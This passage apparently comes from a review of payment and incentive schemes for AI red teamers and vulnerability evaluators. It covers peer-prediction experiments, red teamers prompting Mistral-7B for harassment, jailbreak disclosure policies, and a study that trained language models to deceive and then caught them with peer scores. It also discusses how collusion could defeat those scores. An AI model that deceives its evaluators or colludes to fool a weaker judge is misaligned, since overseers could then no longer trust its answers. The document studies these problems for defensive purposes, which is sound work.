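*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) suggests that dishonesty in such experiments may be partly due to the games having several equilibria. The games with four players suggest that removing the most tempting equilibria isn't enough, but the incentives in those games were weak. In the version where unanimity was unstable, honesty was worth 17 cents a round if the other three players were honest. If the others claimed at random, honesty and lying both paid 81 cents, and more than half of the players did play close to randomly. In the version where unanimity paid little, a player with gummy bears would earn on average 39 cents from honesty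 and 37 cents from lying, even if everyone else was honest.

The comparison with flat pay is also limited evidence against peer scores, because honesty took no effort in this game and players on flat pay had nothing to gain by lying, unlike an evaluator with a $10,000 offer from a private buyer. The more worrying result for a sponsor is that players found a profitable lie within 20 rounds without communicating. Professional evaluators who work under the same contract for years, and can see how others report, would probably find it too.

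### When honesty takes work

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, describes more encouraging results for tasks that require effort. In a trial by Karger and colleagues, 1,284 people recruited through Prolific, an online research panel, each made ten forecasts. Some received flat pay, some earned more for being close to the true outcome, and some earned more for being close to the forecasts of a separate group of skilled forecasters. The people scored against skilled forecasters were more accurate than those on flat pay. They were slightly less accurate than those scored against the truth, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources.

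This is closer to having experts check evaluators' ratings than to scoring evaluators against each other, because participants had good reason to expect the skilled forecasters to be right. The review also warns that such a score may discourage people from using information that the comparison group lacks. This would be a serious drawback in red teaming, where an evaluator is most valuable when it knows something everyone else has missed.

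Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested a related method, peer betting, in which people bet on what others will report. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of marbles was the correct one. The experimenters explained the payments in full but did not hint that honesty was the best strategy. According to the review, peer betting increased effort and honesty.

Many other experiments used the Bayesian truth serum, in which people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The sponsor therefore doesn't need to know in advance how strongly people's answers are correlated. In experiments by Weaver and Prelec, participants said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. When the experimenters paid them for each name they claimed to recognise, they claimed more invented names. This bias almost disappeared when the experimenters also told them that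 honest answers would earn the most.

Most of these experiments made that promise without explaining how the payments worked, so they mainly tested whether people believed it. The promise is also true only if the other participants are honest. Barrage and Lee used the same approach with students voting on whether to donate money. 40% voted to donate when the donation was real, and 81% when it was hypothetical. The promise lowered the hypothetical figure to 66%, but it affected only women and inexperienced participants. A testing firm that reads its contract closely is unlikely to take such a promise on trust. One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments provides slightly better evidence for the payments themselves. Participants saw their scores but received no promise, and they still claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on.

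### Paying red teamers for novelty

A sponsor can also tie a red teamer's pay to other people's results by paying more for findings that differ from earlier ones. Rehse, Valet and Walter tried this in two experiments with preregistered hypotheses, reported in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (2025). The paper is an unfinished draft with several tables missing. It reports 521 and 554 recruits, but elsewhere describes the two experiments as having "over 200" participants.

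The participants came from Prolific and tried to make Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, produce harassing messages. An automated tool scored each reply for harassment from 0 to 1. Each reply also received a novelty score based on how much its meaning differed from that of the most similar earlier message. The control group's bonus was proportional to the harassment score, while the novelty group's was proportional to the product of the two scores.

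The novelty score ran from 0 to 1 in the first experiment, so it could only reduce the bonus, and from 1 to 2 in the second, so it could only increase it. Suppose a reply scored 0.8 for harassment and was halfway up the novelty scale. A participant in the control group would earn 0.8 times the full bonus in either experiment, while one in the novelty group would earn 0.4 times the full bonus in the first and 1.2 times in the second.

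Rehse and colleagues expected novelty pay to produce more harassment when each reply was weighted by its novelty. They found the opposite in both experiments, using each participant's best reply from each of three chats (p = 0.025 and p = 0.037). These p-values come from one-sided tests in the direction opposite to the hypothesis, and two-sided tests would roughly double them, so the evidence that novelty pay backfired is moderate. The novelty group was worse at getting harassing replies, and its best replies were only slightly more novel.

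The draft also reports that novelty pay produced more novelty-weighted harassment per unit of bonus in the first experiment and less in the second. Much of this follows from the payment formulas. In the first experiment, the control group earned money for all its harassment, while the novelty group earned money only for what remained after the novelty discount. In the second, the novelty group earned more than the control group for the same reply.

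Among replies above a minimum harassment score, the novelty group's were significantly more novel in both experiments. A sponsor might therefore get better results by paying for novelty only when a finding is serious enough. But this comparison leaves out replies that fell below the minimum, which were more common in the novelty group, so the difference may partly reflect which participants reached it.

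Experienced red teamers may be better able to pursue harm and novelty at once than people from a general panel. Rehse and colleagues conclude that recruiting skilled people is essential. The experiments can't show whether novelty pay affects honesty, because the platform recorded every message, so nobody could hide a finding.

### How instructions change what red teamers find

The right payment also depends on how likely an evaluator is to find something, which may depend on the instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 190 automated red-teaming methods and 38 exercises that used people. Incentives were one of thirteen features that varied. Those for people ranged from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety, while those for AI agents were reward signals or orders to comply.

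Feffer and colleagues then ran simulations with no human participants and therefore no payments. They adapted instructions from five real exercises to three kinds of harm, each described at three levels of detail. One language model used the instructions to write attacks, five models served as targets, and another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions described the harm most broadly, 16.1% at the middle level of detail and 17.3% at the most specific. Success rates varied more with other features of the instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they didn't. However, the examples and definitions came with the five original texts and were not varied separately, so other differences between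 the texts may explain these gaps.

The evaluator who spends $6,000 on testing and has a 30% chance of finding a vulnerability needs a bounty of at least $20,000 to make testing worthwhile. If instructions without examples reduced that chance by a third, to 20%, the minimum bounty would rise to $30,000. This example is only illustrative, since human evaluators may respond differently from the simulated attackers. Still, a sponsor that compares evaluators' reports has good reason to give them all the same instructions.

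### Peer scores for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to AI models, which here take the place of the evaluators. Two models answer the same question. A third, called the expert, predicts the second model's answer before and after seeing the first model's answer. The first model's score is

log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer),

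where P is the probability that the expert assigns. If seeing the first answer raises the probability of the second from 10% to 20%, the first model scores log 2, or about 0.69. If it doesn't change the probability, the first model scores zero. Models that always give the same answer therefore gain nothing.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models start with the same beliefs, and that no other equilibrium pays more on average. Honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are many models whose beliefs vary but come from the same population.

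In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores over answers with low ones. These answers came from four copies of a model, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The questions covered 85 subjects, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure the results. The second round of training restored most of the accuracy lost in the first. It worked better than training the model on direct ratings from a judge, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

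In another experiment, the researchers told some copies of a model to be honest and others to be deceptive, then tested how well different scores distinguished the two. Direct ratings did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer scores became more reliable as the size gap widened and as more models took part, and they still worked when the models being scored were over 100 times larger than the expert.

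This is promising for sponsors that use a weak AI model to check the work of stronger ones. But the second experiment tested only whether peer scores detect deception. The training experiment comes closer to testing an incentive, although its deception came from examples the researchers supplied rather than from anything the model stood to gain. The proofs cover only models that deceive alone, and Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as a hard problem that needs more research. If most of the models gave the same false answer, each copy might help the expert predict the others and so earn a high score.

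### Catching people who copy a language model

Human evaluators can also defeat peer scores by copying answers from the same language model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models for a summarising task. The paper's method adapts Correlated Agreement. The sponsor first gets its own answers from a language model. When subtracting agreement on unrelated cases, the sponsor uses only those where the model gave the same answer as on the case being scored.

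The named-chemical shortcut from the earlier example shows why this helps. Evaluators who used it earned 0.18 per case, and honest ones earned 0.06. Suppose the sponsor groups cases using the same shortcut and compares only cases within the same group. Evaluators who use the shortcut then agree as often on unrelated cases as on shared ones, so they earn zero. Honest evaluators still earn 0.06, because the shortcut has nothing to do with severity.

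Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real labels from crowd workers. One set of workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, and another had compared pairs of AI answers to 10,461 prompts. The researchers replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen original worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

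| Task | Simple agreement | Correlated Agreement | Correlated Agreement adjusted for GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Better of two AI answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The adjustment made little difference to the average score for the comments, but a large difference for comparing AI answers. It also made bad failures less likely. In the worst tenth of simulations for comparing AI answers, ordinary Correlated Agreement scored 0.43 or lower, while the adjusted version scored 0.77 or lower.

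The method's strongest guarantee requires the sponsor's answers to account for nearly all of the correlation between different workers' copied answers, and between copied answers and the truth. The data did not support this, even when the sponsor and the cheaters used the same model. In that case, though, human answers were generally more closely related to each other than to copied ones after the adjustment. This weaker condition is enough to catch workers who copy some or all of their answers, but not those who form their own judgement and then strategically combine it with the model's. A sponsor would also need to guess which model its evaluators use, and would need many cases. The workers in these datasets labelled between about 70 and 180 items each on average, whereas an evaluator may have only a few vulnerabilities to rate.

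### Predictions that failed and predictions nobody tested

Gao and colleagues note that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser expected people to choose the honest equilibrium naturally, because they could not easily communicate or would prefer to be honest. The results of the sweets game contradict this, at least for people who play repeatedly and see each other's claims. They support the warning that people will be drawn to dishonest equilibria if those pay better. The forecasting and marble experiments give more support to the prediction that such payments can motivate effort.

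Negative side payments are a much bigger gap in the evidence. Gao and colleagues never paid less than $0.10 per round, so that players wouldn't go to extremes to avoid getting nothing. The red teamers' bonuses could not fall below zero either. These experiments can't show whether evaluators would accept a contract that might leave them owing the sponsor money, or how much extra they would charge for the risk. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, studied how much peer scores vary, using three million assessments from online courses. But they simulated the scores, so their results can't show how people would react to losing money.

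None of these experiments tested full surplus extraction, which requires people to have correlated reservation values and the option to refuse the contract. A small test would be easy to run. Experimenters could give each participant in a pair an item worth $2 or $10 to that person, with values that match 80% of the time. Participants could keep the item's value or sell the item under the original bet, scaled down so that a high claim earns $12.67 on a match and costs 67 cents otherwise. The experimenters could then count how many people refuse and how many lie. If values matched only 55% of the time, a high claim would earn $46 on a match and cost $34 otherwise, so each participant would need at least $34 to cover a possible loss.

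Participants in the experiments also never faced the most important choice in a bounty programme, which is whether to hand over proof for a bounty or withhold it and sell it to someone else.

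## Observation: bounty programmes and evaluators' contracts

People who find bugs in ordinary software routinely make that choice, and the companies that run bounty programmes keep records of the reports they receive and the rewards they pay. Rewards in Google's main programme hardly changed from 2013 until July 2024, when the company raised them. The maximum for a bug in its most sensitive systems, called Tier 0, went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses this change to measure how strongly rewards affect bug reporting.

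### What happened when Google raised its rewards

Wang and colleagues are affiliated with Google and had access to its private records. They counted the distinct bugs that researchers reported each month from January 2023 to December 2024, excluding those from grants and special events. The programme's data covered 957 bugs from 487 researchers. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes whose posted rewards had stayed much the same since 2022. They stopped at the end of 2024 because AI tools and reward increases at other companies changed the market in 2025.

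The paper's main measure is the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 1 means doubling the pay doubles the number of bugs.

| Type of bug | Bugs per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
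| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

For Tier 0 bugs the elasticity was 7.24, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44. The interval is wide because there were few such bugs. The published shares imply about six in the eighteen months before the change and about twenty in the six months after.

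Monthly averages can rise for many reasons, so Wang and colleagues also looked for a sudden jump in July 2024. Tier 0 bugs jumped by about 2.3 a month (p = 0.028). The evidence for a jump in exceptionally good reports was weaker (p = 0.067), and neither severe bugs nor the total clearly jumped. The comparison programmes showed no significant change in any type of bug. When Wang and colleagues excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own programme in October 2024, high-value bugs still increased but the total did not.

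Another reason the elasticities are rough is that average pay depends on which bugs people send in, as well as on the posted rewards. In the comparison programmes, the average reward rose by 76% although the posted rewards had not changed.

After Google raised its bounties for everyone, its monthly bill for high and critical bugs rose by about $93,000, or roughly $17,100 for each additional bug. More than half of the increase, about $52,000, came from paying a higher average reward on the ten or so bugs a month it was already getting. Some of that $52,000 may have bought better bugs, and the remainder is like the rent in the two-value example.

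Both veterans and newcomers contributed to the increase in high-value bugs. Veterans, who had submitted to the programme before, found more Tier 0 bugs and wrote more of the exceptional reports. Medium-value bugs became a smaller share of the total, so veterans may have switched targets. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but several of those who arrived after the change were unusually productive, and few had come from Google's other programmes.

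Wang and colleagues suggest that bounty programmes have two kinds of participant. Professionals treat bug hunting as income and choose programmes that pay well. Others come across a bug while using a product and report it if the reward makes writing it up worthwhile, so a larger reward hardly affects them. If this is right, a sponsor that wants more severe findings should raise only the top rewards, as Google did.

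### What a count of reports leaves out

Google's records contain only the number of reports, which depends on both how many bugs researchers find and what share of them they report. Suppose researchers find ten serious bugs a month and report four, and a higher bounty then doubles the reports to eight. They may be reporting more of the same ten bugs, so that they withhold two instead of six. Or they may be searching harder, finding twenty and reporting the same share as before, so that they withhold twelve.

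The timing of the jump in Tier 0 bugs is weak evidence that some researchers had been holding bugs back. Researchers can submit a withheld bug as soon as the reward goes up, whereas finding a new one can take months. But the jump could also have happened because skilled researchers quickly moved to better-paid targets, and twenty bugs are too few to tell these explanations apart.

The records also contain no offers from other buyers. Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers tend to pay orders of magnitude more than bounty programmes, but for a much narrower selection of bugs. They knew of no major changes at competing programmes during the study, though they could not check every broker. The elasticities therefore describe how researchers responded to Google's prices while other prices were apparently steady. A sponsor can't use them to work out how much it must pay to outbid a particular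 broker.

A planted vulnerability would give better evidence about an evaluator's silence, but only if nobody who searched could miss it.

### Why researchers join programmes and leave them

Google's programme was more than a decade old when it raised its rewards, and many programmes find bugs more slowly as they age. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations, using data up to February 2016. The rate of discovery typically peaked within weeks of launch and then declined in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. With that decline, a programme receives about 40% as many bugs in its fiftieth week as in its fifth. Some programmes were exceptions, such as Twitter's, where the rate stayed almost constant.

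Bugs found later in a programme earned higher rewards on average, but the chance of finding one fell faster than the reward rose, so researchers did better by moving to a newly opened programme. Maillart and colleagues also found that each person could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme, and attribute this to differences in skill and outlook. This favours bringing in new people over paying the same ones to keep looking, and is a reason not to rely on one or two regular contractors for AI evaluations.

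A sponsor might instead raise the bounty steadily as bugs become harder to find. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by Ozment for a reward that grows over time and goes only to the first person to report a bug. The growth compensates people for harder searches, but it also rewards them for delaying a report. Suppose the bounty starts at $10,000 and rises by $100 a day, and somebody else has a 0.5% chance of reporting the same bug on any given day. At first, waiting a day adds $100 to the bounty but carries an expected loss of about $50. The finder does best to wait 100 days, until the bounty reaches $20,000. If the daily chance is 1%, the finder does best to report at once. A rising bounty is therefore safest for bugs that several people are likely to find.

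Surveys give some idea of what participants want besides money. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list what influenced them, had 159 hunters rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. Rewards and the chance to learn were the most important benefits. When choosing between programmes, hunters cared most about scope (which systems and bugs a programme accepts). The worst problems were slow or absent replies and disputes over how serious a bug was.

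Reputation ranked among the least important motives. This matters for the model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, in which a sponsor can replace part of the bounty with public credit. Sridhar and Ng, whom Oyama and colleagues cite, studied more than 3,800 months of HackerOne programme data. They found that larger bounties brought in few extra reports and inferred that researchers care mainly about things other than money. Oyama and colleagues take the main alternative to be reputation, but Akgul and colleagues' results suggest it is learning. The weak response to money is also what Wang and colleagues would expect if most participants report only the bugs they stumble on.

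Like the Google data, the survey is unlikely to include people who sell every finding to brokers, because Akgul and colleagues recruited many of their participants from people with public bug reports. Participants may also have claimed more respectable motives than their behaviour would support.

### Barriers against worthless reports

Oyama and colleagues list the ways bounty platforms have made it harder to submit reports since AI tools made it easy to generate plausible but worthless ones. Immunefi lets newcomers send one report a day until they have earned a reward. Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam, but refunds it if the researcher made an honest mistake. Since 2023, Sherlock has withheld pay from researchers who have too few valid reports or too low a share of valid reports. In March 2026, Bugcrowd announced permanent bans for people who submit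 low-effort reports in bulk. In May 2026, GitHub began to require a working demonstration of every bug.

Such rules also burden people with real findings. Oyama and colleagues extend the race between ethical and malicious hackers in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* by adding a participation cost for ethical hackers and a review cost for the vendor. Ethical hackers join only if they expect to earn more than their participation cost. The rules don't affect attackers, who never use the platform.

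In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert hackers from about 26 to 9. If reviewing reports costs nothing, the vendor's total costs rise by 9%, because attackers reach more of the severe bugs first. As reviewing becomes more expensive, the saving from fewer reports grows until it offsets this increase. Vendors with the most to lose from an attack need the largest savings to break even. A vendor that can freely adjust its bounty never gains from the rules in the main example, because it could discourage reports more cheaply by lowering the bounty.

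The platform may not notice the harm, because the remaining hackers face less competition and each wins rewards more often. Figures such as the average reward per active hacker therefore improve while the vendor becomes less safe.

However, the model leaves out the main benefit of such rules, which is deterring people who submit reports without searching. It assumes that reports increase with genuine searching and includes no spam, so it can't be used to estimate how much a vendor gains from this deterrence. Its conclusion is best read as a warning about rules that also deter experts.

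Oyama and colleagues offer vendors a test. A rule has certainly helped if it saved more money on bounties and reviewing than the cost of an attack multiplied by the number of valid severe reports lost. Suppose a rule saves $200,000 a year and an attack costs $80,000. If the vendor receives two fewer valid severe reports that year, the rule has helped. If it receives three fewer, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may not have found all three bugs. The vendor can count lost reports only by comparing periods, and other things may have changed between them.

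Demands for proof can also exclude genuine findings. Oyama and colleagues describe how GitGuardian, a security company, reported leaked private keys and got no reward, because the reviewers wanted a demonstration that would have amounted to an attack. Similarly, to prove that a jailbreak yields usable instructions for a weapon, an AI evaluator may have to produce the instructions and perhaps test them. The theory assumes that anyone who has made a real finding can easily provide hard evidence, but obtaining it could be dangerous or illegal in these cases.

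### What AI developers pay for

Many AI companies had no bounty programme to which such rules could apply. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 40% of 264 vendors offered rewards for bugs. Another 16% had a formal policy for accepting reports but paid nothing, and some gave only a contact address. Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI-specific problems.

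Those that did were most willing to accept problems that resemble ordinary security failures. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, but only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted those. Google said it excluded them because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. OpenAI argued that such problems can't be fixed one at a time, and directed people to a separate channel that paid no reward.

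Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes that published rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same price list for AI vulnerabilities as for other bugs, nine paid more for them than for most ordinary bugs of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI vulnerability than its highest reward for an ordinary bug. These are the usual price lists, in which the reward depends on the type and severity of the finding.

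These policies date from August 2025 or earlier. A year later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among leading developers, had a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both paid bounties for jailbreaks that produce information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only to researchers they had accepted into their programmes. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from theirs.

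Without a reporting route, serious findings can go unanswered. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's account, and Gleave has a stake in the matter because he runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But their description of what the programmes exclude agrees with the earlier survey of policies.

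A developer may prefer not to know about its model's risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of those risks could later help people sue the developer for negligence. The theory assumes that the sponsor values reports and only wants to pay as little as possible for them. A developer that expects a report to cost it more in liability than the fix is worth won't offer to pay for one, so the sponsor has to be someone else, such as a regulator, an insurer or a fund.

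### Secrecy, grading and legal risk

The weapons-related programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic also required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's terms barred researchers from revealing jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, even after it had fixed them. OpenAI's agreement covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

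Some secrecy is necessary, because criminals could use a jailbreak before the developer fixes it. But a permanent ban on publication increases what the developer must pay for an honest report. If the developer only asked for a delay, the finder in the earlier example, who valued a conference talk at $2,000, could report the finding without payment and still give the talk. Under a permanent ban, the developer has to pay at least $2,000 to make up for the lost talk.

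Signing costs a researcher more when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements don't clearly allow the researcher to report it to the other companies. Suppose three developers would each pay $8,000 for it. A researcher who signs with one and so can't approach the others gives up $16,000, and the first developer would have to raise its bounty by that amount to make signing worthwhile. The other two developers would also remain exposed to the jailbreak.

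Anthropic has tried a more open arrangement for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its programme for Claude Fable 5 let anyone submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers could tell other affected companies, and could publish once they had agreed the timing with Anthropic. Because the programme paid nothing, it should attract people who want publicity or want the problem fixed, but do little to attract those who would sell to a private buyer. A bounty with a time-limited ban on publication would appeal to both groups.

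Developers also decide how serious each finding is, often by unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a developer that advertises its safeguards has a reason to grade jailbreaks leniently. Lenient grading also saves the developer money if the bounty depends on severity.

As with duplicates, evaluators who expect this will discount the advertised reward. Suppose a severe finding should earn $20,000, but evaluators think there is a one-in-three chance that the developer will call it moderate and pay $5,000. They would then expect only $15,000 on average. To raise that average to $20,000, the developer would have to advertise $27,500. Independent grading would provide the same incentive for $20,000 plus the grader's fee.

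Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. They also welcome a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A published scale makes a grade easier to challenge, but the appeal matters more because the developer still has an interest in giving a low grade.

Legal risk also discourages reporting. Testing a model for harmful outputs usually breaks its terms of use, and reporting the results reveals the tester's identity to the developer. A researcher who sees a 1% chance of $200,000 in legal costs needs $2,000 more to come forward, and a risk-averse one needs more. A safe harbour, a promise not to pursue people who test in good faith, can reduce this risk at little expense to the developer. Akgul and colleagues found that bug hunters valued such promises.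 Piao and colleagues found them in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. But the promise may not cover jailbreaks if the programme excludes them. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop that called for legal protection for outside evaluators of AI in general.

### Who pays contracted evaluators

Evaluators who work under contract face less legal risk but depend more on the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that organisations that assess AI systems get their money from both philanthropy and developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that the developer controls the terms even when it isn't paying, and mentions reports of restricted access and very short deadlines.

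This dependence works like a reservation value, even with no outside buyer. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $100,000 a year from one developer, and expects a damaging report to raise the chance of losing next year's contract by 20 percentage points. Silence is then worth $20,000 to the evaluator, before counting later years, so a bonus of $10,000 per finding would not be enough to make it report.

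Undisclosed funding makes the problem harder to judge from outside. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI paid another organisation to create it, and both kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it promoted partly with its FrontierMath score. OpenAI had promised not to train the model on the problems, but only verbally. This doesn't prove that the score was wrong, but readers lacked a fact they needed to decide how far to trust it.

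*Frontier AI Auditing* compares the risk with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditors competing for clients had reasons to approve whatever they saw. It lists other possible sources of money, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, the paper finds little evidence about how well these alternatives work and doesn't recommend any one of them.

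Changing who pays would also solve only part of the problem. In the example above, an insurer could guarantee the evaluator's $100,000 a year, but the evaluator would still have a reason to keep quiet if the developer could refuse to let it test the next model. The payer would need the power to choose the evaluator as well, and the developer would need to be bound to accept that choice.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed independent evaluators in their companies, with access similar to an employee's, including to unreleased models. This should help evaluators find vulnerabilities and make it harder for the developer to conceal them. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reports that disputes over publishing the results have already begun. The important details for payment are who pays the embedded evaluators,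 who can dismiss them, and whether they need the developer's permission to report to anyone else.

Evaluators have begun to set conditions of their own. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, proposed minimum conditions covering access to models, conflicts of interest and contingent compensation, which is pay that depends on the result (Dave, Truong and colleagues, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026). Rules about contingent pay need careful wording, because a ban on all of it would forbid bounties for demonstrated vulnerabilities as well as fees that a developer pays only if it likes the conclusion. Such a fee is close to a bribe, whereas a bounty rewards the evaluator for bad news.

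How evaluators' conflicts of interest affect the wider market is hard to predict. Dave and colleagues built a simulation in which AI developers, evaluators, customers, regulators and investors respond to one another. In one small comparison, the evaluator earned money from the developers whose models it ranked. This either increased or decreased the dominance of a few developers, depending on whether fixed rules or language models made the developers' decisions. The simulation covers public rankings rather than vulnerability reports, and Dave and colleagues intend it to suggest hypotheses, so it can't justify choosing one payment model over another.

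The field's small size is a more immediate constraint. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI systems. METR, one of the best-known organisations, had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. A sponsor that wants to compare evaluators' reports will often have to choose among organisations whose staff know each other, so pairing evaluators at random gives little protection against collusion.

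### How practice compares with the theory

The following table sets the main contract terms from the theory beside the arrangements described above.

| Term | What the theory suggests | What programmes and contracts do |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a finding | A flat bounty is simple but leaves rent; bets on others' reports can recover it if evaluators' values are strongly correlated | Price lists by type and severity; some AI channels pay nothing |
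| Pay for finding nothing | Worthwhile mainly when the sponsor can verify the work | Bounties pay nothing; contracted evaluators rely on developers' fees and philanthropy |
| Duplicates | A shared prize costs the same on average as separate bounties and removes the gain from sharing a finding | The first valid report wins in the race that Oyama and colleagues model |
| Penalties | Charge an evaluator who stays silent about something another evaluator demonstrates | Lost deposits, limits on submissions, withheld pay and bans for poor reports |
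| Judge of severity | Independent experts, or other evaluators if they share no shortcut | Usually the company that pays the reward |

In the theory, evaluators lose money for reporting too little, while on bounty platforms they lose money or access for reporting too much. The platforms' approach is understandable, since a worthless report takes up a reviewer's time at once, while a hidden vulnerability may never come to light. But their penalties can make underreporting worse. Under a rule like Sherlock's, a researcher whose share of valid reports is close to the minimum has a reason to hold back a finding that reviewers might reject, even if it is probably real.

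The duplicate rule makes one researcher's pay depend on another's report. Its effect is much weaker than the side payments in the theory, because the slower researcher merely earns nothing. Even so, Oyama and colleagues cite evidence that when more people took up bug hunting during the COVID-19 pandemic, duplicates increased disproportionately and the expected reward for valid work fell. The anti-spam rules they list depend on a researcher's past record, not on whether other people's reports agree with the researcher's own.

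A single developer is badly placed to run side payments. It sees only the reports people choose to send it, so it can't reliably measure how often evaluators find the same things, and evaluators have reason to distrust its account of what others reported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would accept jailbreaks affecting any developer, grade them on a common scale, notify every affected company, and pay bounties from money the companies contribute. They want it to speed up fixes and treat researchers more fairly. The clearing house could also measure how much evaluators' findings overlap across developers, and act as the independent organiser that deposits require.

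Part of this system already exists in an early form. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to respond.
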